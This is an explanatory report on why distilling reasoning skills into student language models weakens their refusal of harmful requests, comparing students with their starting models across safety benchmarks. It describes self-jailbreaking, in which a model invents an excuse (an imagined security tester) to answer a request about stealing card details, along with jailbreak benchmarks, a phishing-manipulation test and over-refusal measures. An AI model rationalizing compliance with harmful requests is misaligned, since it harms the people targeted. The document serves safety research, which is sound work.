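# Why capability-focused distillation weakens a student model's safety behavior

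## Distillation, refusal and the proposed explanations

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It began as a form of compression, in which a small network learned to reproduce the probabilities that a large network gave to each possible answer. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, for language models, people now use the term for almost any training of a smaller model on a stronger model's text, often to transfer one skill such as mathematics or coding.

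In capability-focused distillation, the developer trains a student model on teacher outputs chosen to improve a skill, with no safety aim. Many students already refuse harmful requests before this training starts. Several research groups have found that these students often refuse fewer such requests afterwards, even when the training text contains nothing harmful. Researchers disagree about why, and their explanations differ on a few details of how the training works.

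### One example, from question to weight update

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a training set of 1,000 difficult questions. In one, Alice and Bob each flip a coin until it lands heads, and the task is to find the expected number of flips Alice made, given that Bob needed more. The researchers sent the question to a teacher model, Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, which returned a reasoning trace (the intermediate working that a reasoning model writes before its final answer) and a solution. In the trace, Gemini defined the two flip counts as random variables, found that Bob's count is larger one time in three, summed a series to reach 4/3, and then tried a second route by symmetry.

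The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. During training, it received the question followed by the teacher's text, rather than having to solve the puzzle itself. At each position in that text, the training program computed the probability the student gave to the teacher's next token (a word or piece of a word), then adjusted the student's weights to raise it. The student was trained to predict only the trace and the solution, not the question. Five passes through the 1,000 examples took 315 updates and 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

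*Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) also describes this ordinary pipeline, in which a teacher produces prompts, traces and answers, and a smaller model trains on them. Many developers add a correctness filter, which keeps a teacher answer only if it matches a known solution or passes a test. Muennighoff and colleagues' grader judged 53.6% of the solutions correct, but they kept the others too because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning.

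### The two loss functions

The procedure above is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Write $x$ for a prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the target answer and its tokens, $\mathcal{D}$ for the training set, and $q_\theta$ for the student, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. SFT minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

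Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training set, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the target before token $t$. Because of the logarithm, a token to which the student gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a token at probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The pressure to change is therefore greatest where the teacher wrote something the student would rarely have written.

A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities, and not just its text, can use more of them. This is logit distillation, after the raw scores (logits) from which a model computes its probabilities. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, use a common mixture:

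$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\log q_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log p(y\mid x) - \log q_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The teacher is $p$, and $q_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the student's probability for a whole answer, the product of its token probabilities. The first term, cross-entropy, is the SFT loss on the reference answers in the dataset. The second term pulls the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and Budathoki and colleagues set it to 0.5. When $\alpha = 0$ and the teacher wrote the reference answers, the formula reduces to SFT on teacher text.

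$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$ is an instance of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{z} P(z)\,\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}.$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability under $P$ to its probability under $Q$, averaged over outcomes $z$ drawn from $P$. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

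Suppose a student starts its answer to a harmful request with "I" (as in "I cannot") 90% of the time and with "Sure" 10% of the time, and that after training the split is even. The KL divergence of the old distribution from the new is $0.9\log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. In the other direction it is about 0.51, so the order matters. In distillation, forward KL averages over the teacher's outputs and reverse KL over the student's. Lambert shows that SFT on a fixed teacher's text amounts to minimizing forward KL, because cross-entropy equals that divergence plus a term that depends only on the teacher. Safety researchers also use KL to measure drift, by comparing a student before and after training at each token position.

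### How a model comes to refuse, and how researchers score it

A pretrained model continues text and has no settled habit of refusing requests, so developers train it to refuse in later stages. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual mixture as SFT on demonstrations of good behavior, followed by training on preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to score answers as people would, and the language model is trained to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization omits the scoring model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The resulting refusals tend to open with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize".

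The starting model is the exact checkpoint from which distillation begins. It may have gone through all of these stages or only pretraining, and if it has only been pretrained, it has little refusal behavior to lose. A fair measurement compares the student with its own starting model, not with a safer model from the same family.

Safety training and ordinary use both put a model's input in a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark user and assistant turns. In the typical template Lambert describes, one marker opens each turn and names the speaker, and another closes it. The prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes from there. Budathoki and colleagues contrast this with a non-chat template, which presents the same words as plain text. Reasoning models need further delimiters to separate the reasoning trace from the answer.

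The usual safety score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. A lower ASR is safer. Some authors, including Qi and colleagues, use the term only for requests that come with a trick to defeat refusal. Qi and colleagues call the figure for plain requests the harmfulness rate. Budathoki and colleagues, and Yong and Bach (2025) in *Self-Jailbreaking*, also use ASR for plain harmful requests.

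Each ASR depends on a judge, nearly always another language model, and the judges differ. Qi and colleagues gave a model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 decide whether each answer was harmful. Yong and Bach used the 313 prompts in the StrongREJECT benchmark, with a judge that rates answers from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe) and a cutoff of 2. They scored only the final answer, so harmful material confined to the trace does not count. Budathoki and colleagues ran four benchmarks with three different judges. ASRs from different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable, though a change between two models on the same benchmark is informative.

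A model that declined every request would have a perfect ASR of zero, so careful studies also report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Lambert gives the example of an early chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, on the grounds that harming living beings is wrong. XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, consists largely of harmless questions that are worded alarmingly.

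### Five candidate causes

The simplest explanation is that mathematics and coding datasets contain almost no harmful requests, and so no refusals. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) describes training safety-trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 10,000 examples from a distilled reasoning corpus. A keyword search for dangerous content flagged 146 of them, nearly all science questions that mention the poison ricin. Filtering for correct answers also removes refusals, since a refusal never matches the known solution to a problem. Without refusals among the targets, no term in the loss penalizes updates that weaken refusal. This explains why training does not prevent refusal from weakening, but leaves open what causes the weakening.

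In a more specific explanation, Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of the output. The model then continues naturally from that opening, with a refusal after "I cannot" and compliance after "Sure, here is". Harmless teacher answers open with a restatement of the problem or a first step of working. Training on them makes such openings more likely in general, so a harmful request may get one too. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) offers a way to locate the tokens involved by taking a safety-trained model's answers to harmful questions and finding the tokens whose probabilities differ most between that model and its pretrained version.

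A third view is that the student learns from harmless examples that the assistant does what the user asks. In every example in a mathematics set, the assistant does so. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that the chat template strengthens this lesson. The starting model learned to refuse at the boundary between the user's turn and its own, and training on thousands of helpful answers at that same boundary may weaken the association. On this view, distillation changes how the student treats requests, and the effect may extend beyond the opening words.

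Students that learn from reasoning traces can also become unsafe in another way, which Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking. A reasoning model does this when it invents an excuse for answering a harmful request. For example, a model may answer a question about how to steal customers' credit card details after writing in its trace that the user is perhaps a security professional testing a shop's defenses, even though the user never suggested this. Yong and Bach distinguish self-jailbreaking from forgetting because, on their account, the student still recognizes that the request is harmful, but its new habit of reasoning at length lets it justify answering.

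The last proposed explanation is that refusal weakens because another model wrote the training text. On-policy data come from the current version of the model in training, while off-policy data come from another model or an earlier version, so teacher text is off-policy. It contains many tokens that the student finds improbable, and fitting them may require large changes to weights that also support refusal. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) examines this idea by comparing three groups of students. The first learned from correct answers by a larger model, the second from correct answers that their own starting models had written, and the third by reinforcement learning on answers that they produced during training. If training on off-policy text is what weakens refusal, it should also weaken other skills that the training does not exercise.

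Chen and colleagues' third group used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on its own attempts and rewards it when a program confirms the answer. In the notation above, it maximizes

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{RLVR}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[f(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(q_\theta\,\|\,q_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $f$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it.

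In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) leaves refusal unchanged. They group a model's possible responses to a prompt into paths, each with a fixed chance $g$ of being correct and a fixed chance of being safe. Under the training objective, the best policy's probability for each path is the starting model's probability multiplied by $\exp(g/\beta)$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If correctness and safety are statistically independent across paths, this reweighting leaves average safety unchanged. For a harmful request that can earn no reward, every path gets the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. However, the argument considers each prompt separately, while actual training changes weights that all prompts share, so it makes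 preserved safety under RLVR plausible but does not guarantee it.

### Predictions that tell them apart

All five explanations fit the observation that a student refuses less after harmless training, but they differ on which changes to the training or the test should affect how often it refuses.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| No refusals in the data | The loss depends on how many refusals the training set contains, whoever wrote the text | Other training on equally refusal-free data leaves refusal intact |
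| Overwriting of the first tokens | Damage sits in the first few output positions, and protecting those positions alone preserves refusal | Students still comply when those positions have barely changed |
| Compliance generalizing from harmless examples | The same harmless content does more or less damage depending on how closely its format resembles a helpful chat answer | Format and chat template make no difference |
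| Reasoning that justifies compliance | Turning reasoning off restores refusal, with no retraining | Students that write no traces lose just as much |
| Drift from off-policy text | RLVR on the same harmless prompts is safe | RLVR does as much damage as teacher text |

Few of these tests isolate a single explanation. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), for example, tests students distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the reasoning trace allowed and with it disabled. If refusal returns when the trace is disabled, either self-jailbreaking or the first-token explanation could account for it. Self-jailbreaking is the more obvious explanation, but disabling the trace also makes the output begin with the answer instead of the reasoning, and the start of the answer is where the starting model learned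 to put "I cannot".

RLVR is better for telling the proposed explanations apart. Its prompts can be as free of refusals as any distillation set, and it also rewards the student for solving whatever the user poses, so the explanations based on missing refusals and generalized compliance both predict some loss of safety behavior. Self-jailbreaking also predicts some loss, since a model can learn to reason at length without a teacher. Yong and Bach therefore included models trained by reinforcement learning alone in their tests.

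A further question is whether training removes the internal machinery behind refusal or suppresses it, so that it survives but no longer controls the output. The main tool for telling removal from suppression is the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activations that separates inputs it refuses from inputs it answers. Budathoki and colleagues estimate it by averaging the activations over harmful prompts, subtracting the average over harmless ones, and scaling the difference to length one. They then check how far distillation has turned the direction and how well it still separates the two kinds of prompt. Self-jailbreaking implies suppression, while the other four explanations are compatible with either.

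The causes are not mutually exclusive. A student trained on a teacher's mathematics traces meets all five conditions: no refusals, unfamiliar openings, uniform helpfulness, long reasoning, and text that it did not write. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), a study of distillation meant to make students safer, combines several causes in its explanation, including the known effect of harmless fine-tuning data, safety training that forms only a thin layer over unsafe abilities, the forgetting of earlier training, and flaws in the teacher's own safety that the student magnifies. That last cause requires training prompts on which the teacher can misbehave, and a set of coin-flip puzzles contains few of these.

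## How much safety distilled students lose

Among publicly released students, s1.1 and OpenThinker allow the fairest before-and-after measurements, because both started from safety-trained chat models. Each was built on an Instruct version of Qwen2.5, so there is little doubt about which model to compare it with. The s1.1 models are successors to the s1 student and learned from a similarly small set of 1,000 reasoning examples. OpenThinker comes from OpenThoughts, an open project that builds reasoning datasets.

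Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, tested these students and their starting models on the StrongREJECT prompts and on WildJailbreak, a benchmark whose prompts disguise the harmful request. They used GPT-4o to judge which answers were refusals. They also tested a student from DeepSeek's R1 family.

| Starting model | Student | Refusals on StrongREJECT, before → after | Refusals on WildJailbreak, before → after |
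|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | OpenThinker-7B | 95.2% → 37.3% | 10.7% → 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | OpenThinker-32B | 95.0% → 46.0% | 13.3% → 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1.1-32B | 95.0% → 49.4% | 13.3% → 4.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95.6% → 89.2% | 19.5% → 28.3% |

On plain harmful requests, the three Qwen-based students' refusal rates were 46 to 58 percentage points lower than those of their starting models. The starting models refused about 19 requests in 20, and the students refused fewer than half. The WildJailbreak column is a poor guide to loss because the starting models already failed to refuse at least 80% of disguised requests, so they had little refusal to lose.

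Cho and colleagues also found safety losses in the same two 32B students with different prompts and judges. They used 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets and a HarmBench classifier that labels each answer as harmful or not. On the largest set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave harmful answers 9.9% of the time, compared with 27.5% for OpenThinker and 50.3% for s1.1. On a set of 100 harmful questions, the rates were 10%, 33% and 45%, respectively. Averaged over both students and all the prompts, the rate of harmful answers rose by about 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.7 to 26.7).

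OpenThinker was an exception on two of the five sets, where the HarmBench classifier detected no loss of safety. Its share of harmful responses fell from 6.7% to 5.6% on 178 hate-speech instructions and stayed at 5% on 40 prompts about polarizing topics, while s1.1's share rose to 20.2% and 30% on the same prompts. Both studies found a loss of safety overall, but they differ on its size and on how the students rank. In Zhao and colleagues' test, s1.1 refused slightly more often than OpenThinker, but Cho and colleagues' classifier rated s1.1 more harmful on four of the five sets.

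Cho and colleagues also replaced the chat template with plain labels for the user and the assistant, followed by an instruction to think step by step. This treats both models in a pair alike, but tests neither in the format it was last trained on. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct may refuse more reliably in ordinary use than these figures suggest, which would make the true gap wider. The students may also behave differently with their usual reasoning delimiters.

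Yong and Bach reported the largest losses. On StrongREJECT, the starting models in their study had an attack success rate below 5%, while the nine reasoning models ranged from 60% to 95%. The 7B version of s1.1 reached 80.2%. The comparison with Qwen2.5-Instruct is sound for the three s1.1 models (7B, 14B and 32B) but requires more caution for the other six.

### A student that lost much less

R1-Distill-Llama-70B, in the last row of the table, lost only about six points of refusal on StrongREJECT and became somewhat better at refusing disguised requests. It also started from a safety-trained model, so its small loss should count as much as the large ones.

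*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same pair in English on a wider range of tasks. GPT-4o again judged the answers, and on most of the tests an answer counted as safe only if it contained nothing that helped with the harmful request. On AirBench, a set of 5,694 prompts drawn from government regulations and company policies, the share of safe answers fell from 52.9% to 46.0%. On requests for help with cyberattacks, it fell from 27.1% to 22.3%. The biggest drop, from 70.4% to 43.2%, was on 500 prompts that ask a model to misuse a code interpreter.

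In a fourth test, each model received instructions to run a phishing scam over several turns on another model that played the victim. A conversation counted as safe only if the tested model never attacked. Llama-3.3-70B was safe in 4% of 200 conversations and its student in none. Because Llama's rate was already so low, the test could hardly have shown a large loss of safety.

The AirBench average also combines losses in some categories with gains in others. The student was more than 20 points less safe than Llama-3.3-70B in categories such as security risks and operational misuse, but 11 points safer on hate and toxicity. On the 250 harmless prompts of XSTest, its outright refusals rose from 2.4% to 4.4%. That is only five more prompts, so it is weak evidence of greater caution, but it counts against the idea that the student had simply stopped refusing.

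The same student did even better in Chinese. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) used CHiSafetyBench in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. The benchmark combines multiple-choice questions about risky content with open questions that a model should refuse. On the open questions, the student refused 55.1% of the time and gave harmful answers 3.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% and 6.9% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

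Results were worse on the multiple-choice half, where accuracy fell from 87.4% to 82.6%. Most of that drop came from questions about discrimination, where accuracy fell from 76.5% to 62.2%. The refusal rate on open questions about discrimination also fell, from 25.9% to 19.8%, but refusals on other topics rose enough to increase the overall rate. Multiple-choice accuracy measures whether a model can identify risky content, and that ability can decline even when the model refuses more often.

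It is hard to tell from one pair why this student lost so little, because it differs from the Qwen students in model family, size and training data. In the one comparison of sizes within a family in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, OpenThinker lost 58 points at 7B and 49 at 32B. This hints that larger students may keep more of their safety behavior, but two models are too few to confirm it.

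### Students whose starting model is in doubt

Zhang and colleagues used CHiSafetyBench to test all six R1 students that DeepSeek released, and assumed that each started from an Instruct model. DeepSeek's model card lists a different starting model for five of them. The table shows the starting model from that card alongside Zhang and colleagues' results for the open questions, where "before" means the Instruct model they used for comparison.

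| Student | Starting model on DeepSeek's card | Refusals, before → after | Harmful answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 59.0% → 59.0% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.2% → 60.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% → 59.4% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
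| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

DeepSeek included "Instruct" in the starting model's name only for the 70B student, so its omission for the other five looks deliberate. Those five appear to have started from pretrained models without safety training, two of them specialized in mathematics. Their "before" scores therefore come from safety-trained siblings of the starting models, and a drop from those scores may reflect safety training that the students never had.

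Cho and colleagues tested three 7B models from the Qwen2.5 family before any distillation and found that their rates of harmful answers differed widely. On BeaverTails, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers 14.3% of the time, the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B 26.1%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 62.6%. On 100 prompts about physical safety, the rates were 27%, 45% and 76%, in the same order.

A student of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that gave harmful answers to half of the BeaverTails prompts would seem to have lost 36 points of safety if compared with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even though it would have gained about 13 points over its actual starting model. The same comparison also exaggerates the loss for a student of an ordinary pretrained model, but by less, because that pretrained model and its Instruct version differ by only 12 points on this set.

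Comparing the students with their Instruct siblings should therefore make distillation look more damaging than it was, but Zhang and colleagues still found little damage on the open questions. Where refusal rates fell, they fell by less than five points, and harmful answers became rarer in four of the six comparisons. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions dropped in four comparisons, by up to 9.8 points for the 14B student. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Chinese instructions in the distillation data helped the 8B Llama student, whose accuracy rose by 7.3 points. They may be right, but part of the change could come from the mismatch in starting models.

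The same problem affects some of Yong and Bach's figures. They list the starting models of the 7B and 8B R1 students only as "Qwen" and "Llama-3.1", and they report an ASR below 5% for all their starting models. But Cho and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave harmful answers to between 42% and 76% of prompts, depending on the prompt set. Yong and Bach therefore probably compared at least the Qwen student with a safety-trained model from the same family, rather than with its actual starting model.

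Yong and Bach note that another of their nine models, Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, was trained from the 1.5B R1 student. They trace that student back to Qwen2.5-Instruct, but DeepSeek's model card lists its base model as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Three more of the nine are hard to use as evidence about distillation because two were trained partly with reinforcement learning and Yong and Bach mark the third's training method as unknown.

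The same mistake is possible with other students, such as Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, an open replication of DeepSeek's 7B student that uses 350,000 verified reasoning traces. It started from a variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so comparing its safety with that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would not show how much safety it lost in distillation.

In *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) also cite earlier work by Jiang and colleagues as evidence that R1 students are much less safe than their original base models. They use it to illustrate that reasoning training harms models that began safe, then run their own experiments on the 7B and 14B Qwen students. According to DeepSeek, neither student started from a safety-trained model.

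| Evidence | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Clean: the student started from the safety-trained model used for comparison | s1.1 at 7B, 14B and 32B; OpenThinker at 7B and 32B; R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
| Doubtful: the student apparently started from a model without safety training | R1-Distill-Qwen at 1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B; R1-Distill-Llama-8B; Nemotron, through the 1.5B R1 student |

On plain harmful requests in English, every clean pair shows some loss, from 6 points to 75 or more.

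### What the scores count

Two of the studies tested s1.1-32B on StrongREJECT and got different results. Zhao and colleagues found that it failed to refuse 50.6% of the prompts, whereas Yong and Bach measured an attack success rate of 60% or more for every reasoning model. The two studies nearly agree on the starting models, at about 5% and below 5% respectively. A well-trained chat model tends to give a short, plain refusal that any judge can recognize. Students more often give a response between refusal and compliance, such as a warning followed by general advice, and whether that counts as a failure depends on the scoring rule.

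Yong and Bach's cutoff of 2 is strict. Their judge, GPT-5, gives a 2 to a mostly unhelpful answer that includes one useful detail or some vague guidance, and a 3 to an accurate outline with some specifics. Moving the cutoff to 3 would lower the ASR, though perhaps not by much. About 90% of the s1.1-7B answers they selected for closer study scored 3, but in all of those answers the student's own reasoning had led it to comply, so they may be more harmful than its typical answer.

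Refusal rates are also an imperfect measure of harm, because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. On CHiSafetyBench, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct refused only 63.9% of the open questions but gave no harmful answers. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would have given it an ASR of 36%. The distinction matters less on StrongREJECT, where the requests are more plainly harmful, but it is one reason a fall in refusals does not mean an equal rise in harm.

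Judges can also rate the same text differently. Besides the HarmBench classifier, Cho and colleagues used a model that scores each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful). On the hate-speech instructions, the classifier rated OpenThinker no worse than its starting model, but the average score rose from 0.54 for the starting model to 0.90 for OpenThinker. That difference is several times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenThinker's answers may have become somewhat more harmful without meeting the classifier's requirement of an unambiguous instance of the harmful behavior.

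Xue and Mirzasoleiman scored StrongREJECT answers with a third kind of judge, Meta's safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B. They define their safety score as the share of answers judged harmful but treat higher scores as better, so anyone comparing their numbers with other results would need to check whether a higher score means safer answers.

Results also vary with the length of the reasoning trace. Yong and Bach fixed it at 500 tokens for every model, though many students would normally write far more. Zhao and colleagues sorted StrongREJECT prompts by whether the student did better or worse than its starting model. OpenThinker-32B's traces averaged 1,144 tokens on prompts where it did better and 2,054 on prompts where it did worse. For s1.1-32B, both averages were above 2,600.

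A limit of 500 tokens cuts off most of what these two students would usually write, and it is unclear whether this raises or lowers the attack success rate. The limit might stop a student from reconsidering a bad decision, or it might make the student answer before it has worked out anything dangerous. Traces were longer on the failed prompts, which suggests that brevity helps, but the other traces may be short because a student that refuses early has little more to write. The starting models also refused about 95% of the prompts, so a student could improve on only about 5% of them but could get worse on all the rest.

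All of these figures leave out the reasoning trace. This is reasonable for a before-and-after comparison, since the starting model writes no separate trace, but anyone who runs an open model can read its reasoning. On WildJailbreak, GPT-4o judged 71.8% of R1-Distill-Llama-70B's answers unsafe, compared with 80.4% of its traces. In 17% of cases, the student wrote something unsafe while reasoning and then gave a safe answer.

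An ASR also counts a vague answer the same as a detailed one. Zhou and colleagues took AirBench prompts that both Llama-3.3-70B and its student had answered unsafely, and scored the answers with two reward models trained to predict how helpful people would find them. The student's answers scored higher. In the phishing test, the student's average skill at manipulation rose from 1.61 to 1.96 on a scale from 0 to 5. A student that complies no more often than before can still do more harm, because distillation made it more capable.

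### An unsafe teacher as a confound

Some of the loss could come from the teacher, if its answers to harmful requests were included in the training set. This is plausible when the teacher is DeepSeek-R1. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rate the model's safety without external filters as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues cite a worse result from researchers at the security firm Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania, who got harmful answers from R1 on all 50 prompts they tried.

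The R1 students were also trained on more than mathematics and code. Zhang and colleagues describe the distillation set as 800,000 supervised examples, which matches the collection that Guo and colleagues assembled for R1. About 49% of that collection's 804,745 examples are mathematics and 26% are code, but 22% are general tasks such as creative writing, open-ended questions and role-play.

DeepSeek reused part of this general material from the training data of its earlier chat model, V3. Depending on its contents, the material could have made the students safer or less safe. The reasoning examples came from an intermediate version of R1 that had not yet gone through the training stage in which DeepSeek rewarded harmlessness. This makes R1-Distill-Llama-70B a less pure test of capability-focused distillation than s1.1, which was trained on 1,000 questions in science, mathematics and puzzles.

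Zhou and colleagues also tested the teacher, R1, which allows a rough check of whether the student merely drifted toward its teacher's level of safety. If it did, its scores should fall between those of R1 and its own starting model, Llama-3.3-70B. This was true for the cyberattack requests, where R1 was safe 7.4% of the time, the student 22.3% and Llama 27.1%. But the student was less safe than both models on AirBench (46.0%, compared with 51.6% for R1 and 52.9% for Llama) and on the code-interpreter prompts (43.2%, compared with 49.6% for R1 and 70.4% for Llama). Copying the teacher's overall level of safety cannot explain those two results.

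## Training sets without refusals: prompt choice and answer filters

The first possible cause of these losses is a training set without refusals. Refusals can be missing even if nobody removes them on purpose, because most steps in a distillation pipeline favor complete, checkable answers over refusals.

### Where refusals drop out

Prompt choice prevents most refusals, because developers prefer questions that a program can grade. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training*, prioritized mathematics, code and science sources with reference answers or test cases. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested 62 sources of questions and kept five: a set of mathematics problems written by a language model, two sets of programming challenges, a physics forum and organic chemistry textbooks.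 A few of the chemistry questions might involve dangerous substances, but a teacher would have almost no reason to refuse the rest.

Developers then filter the questions, often by response length. Guha and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini answer each candidate mathematics and science question, and kept the questions with the longest answers. Refusals tend to be short, so a question that GPT-4.1-mini declined would rank near the bottom and be dropped before reaching the teacher. Muennighoff and colleagues favored questions with long reasoning traces when they drew the final s1K set, which also works against short refusals. Earlier, they discarded 4,913 of their 59,029 questions because of errors from the Gemini interface. They do not break these errors down by type, but a provider's safety block can reach a script as an error, and a script that skips failed calls then loses both the harmful prompt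 and its refusal.

Correctness filters reject any refusal by the teacher, but they apply only to prompts with a known solution or a test, and such prompts seldom merit refusal. In the dataset that Zhao, Wang and colleagues built, 38.9% of the examples have a reference answer, 21.9% have test cases and 39.2% have neither. Any harmful requests are most likely in that last group, where a quality judge selects which examples to keep.

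They scored the answers with a small Qwen model and a reward model that rates correctness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then removed any that fell below a threshold. Their grading instructions for correctness give the lowest score to an answer that fails to address the question, as most refusals do. Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, used the same reward model for conversation and general reasoning, combined its ratings of coherence, correctness and helpfulness, and required a score of at least 0.9. A polite refusal is coherent and arguably correct, but it may score poorly on helpfulness. Neither team measured how its judges rate a refusal of a harmful request, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that these filters remove such refusals.

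Even a judge that agrees well with people may not have been tested on refusals. In *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Khan and colleagues checked their judge against human experts on 100 filtered examples and found strong agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect). The examples came from a general-knowledge benchmark and a set of school mathematics problems, which give a model little reason to refuse.

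Format and length checks have mixed effects:

- **Required parts.** Tian, Ji and colleagues kept only examples with both a reasoning trace and an answer. A teacher that thinks before refusing passes this check, but a refusal without a trace fails it.
- **Stated constraints.** For prompts that specify a format, they also had a program check whether the response followed the instructions. If a user asks for a harmful article of 300 words, a one-line refusal fails on word count.
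- **Length limits.** An upper limit spares refusals and a lower limit removes them. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) describes a test of a filter for extremely short examples, which the developers abandoned because it hurt performance.
- **Repetition.** Tian, Ji and colleagues removed 20-token sequences that occurred more than 20 times. Refusals rely on stock phrases, so a teacher that always declines in the same long sentence could trigger this rule if the count runs across the whole dataset.

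*Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba researchers built the DASD models. They prioritized answers containing sentences to which the teacher assigned a much higher probability than the student did, because such sentences seemed to teach the student most. When both models would refuse a request in similar words, the probabilities differ little, so the refusal is less likely to be selected. The difference is large when the teacher complies with a request that the student would have refused. This selection rule could therefore favor the examples that most weaken refusal, although the researchers did not test for this.

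### A worked example

An answer filter changes the distribution that the student learns to imitate. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the teacher's probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $a(x,y)$ be 1 if the filter accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. The filtered target is

$$q(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'} p(y'\mid x)\,a(x,y').$$

Here $q$ is the target distribution, $q_\theta$ is the student, and $Z(x)$ is the probability that an answer to $x$ passes the filter. If the filter rejects every refusal, $q$ assigns refusals zero probability, however often the teacher refused.

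Suppose 200 of 10,000 prompts merit refusal, and the teacher refuses 180 of them and answers the other 20. The developer's filter accepts only completed answers, so it removes the 180 refusals and keeps the 20 harmful answers. If all 9,800 harmless answers pass, the student trains on 9,820 examples. Although the teacher refused 90% of the harmful requests, every harmful request left in the training set is paired with a compliant answer.

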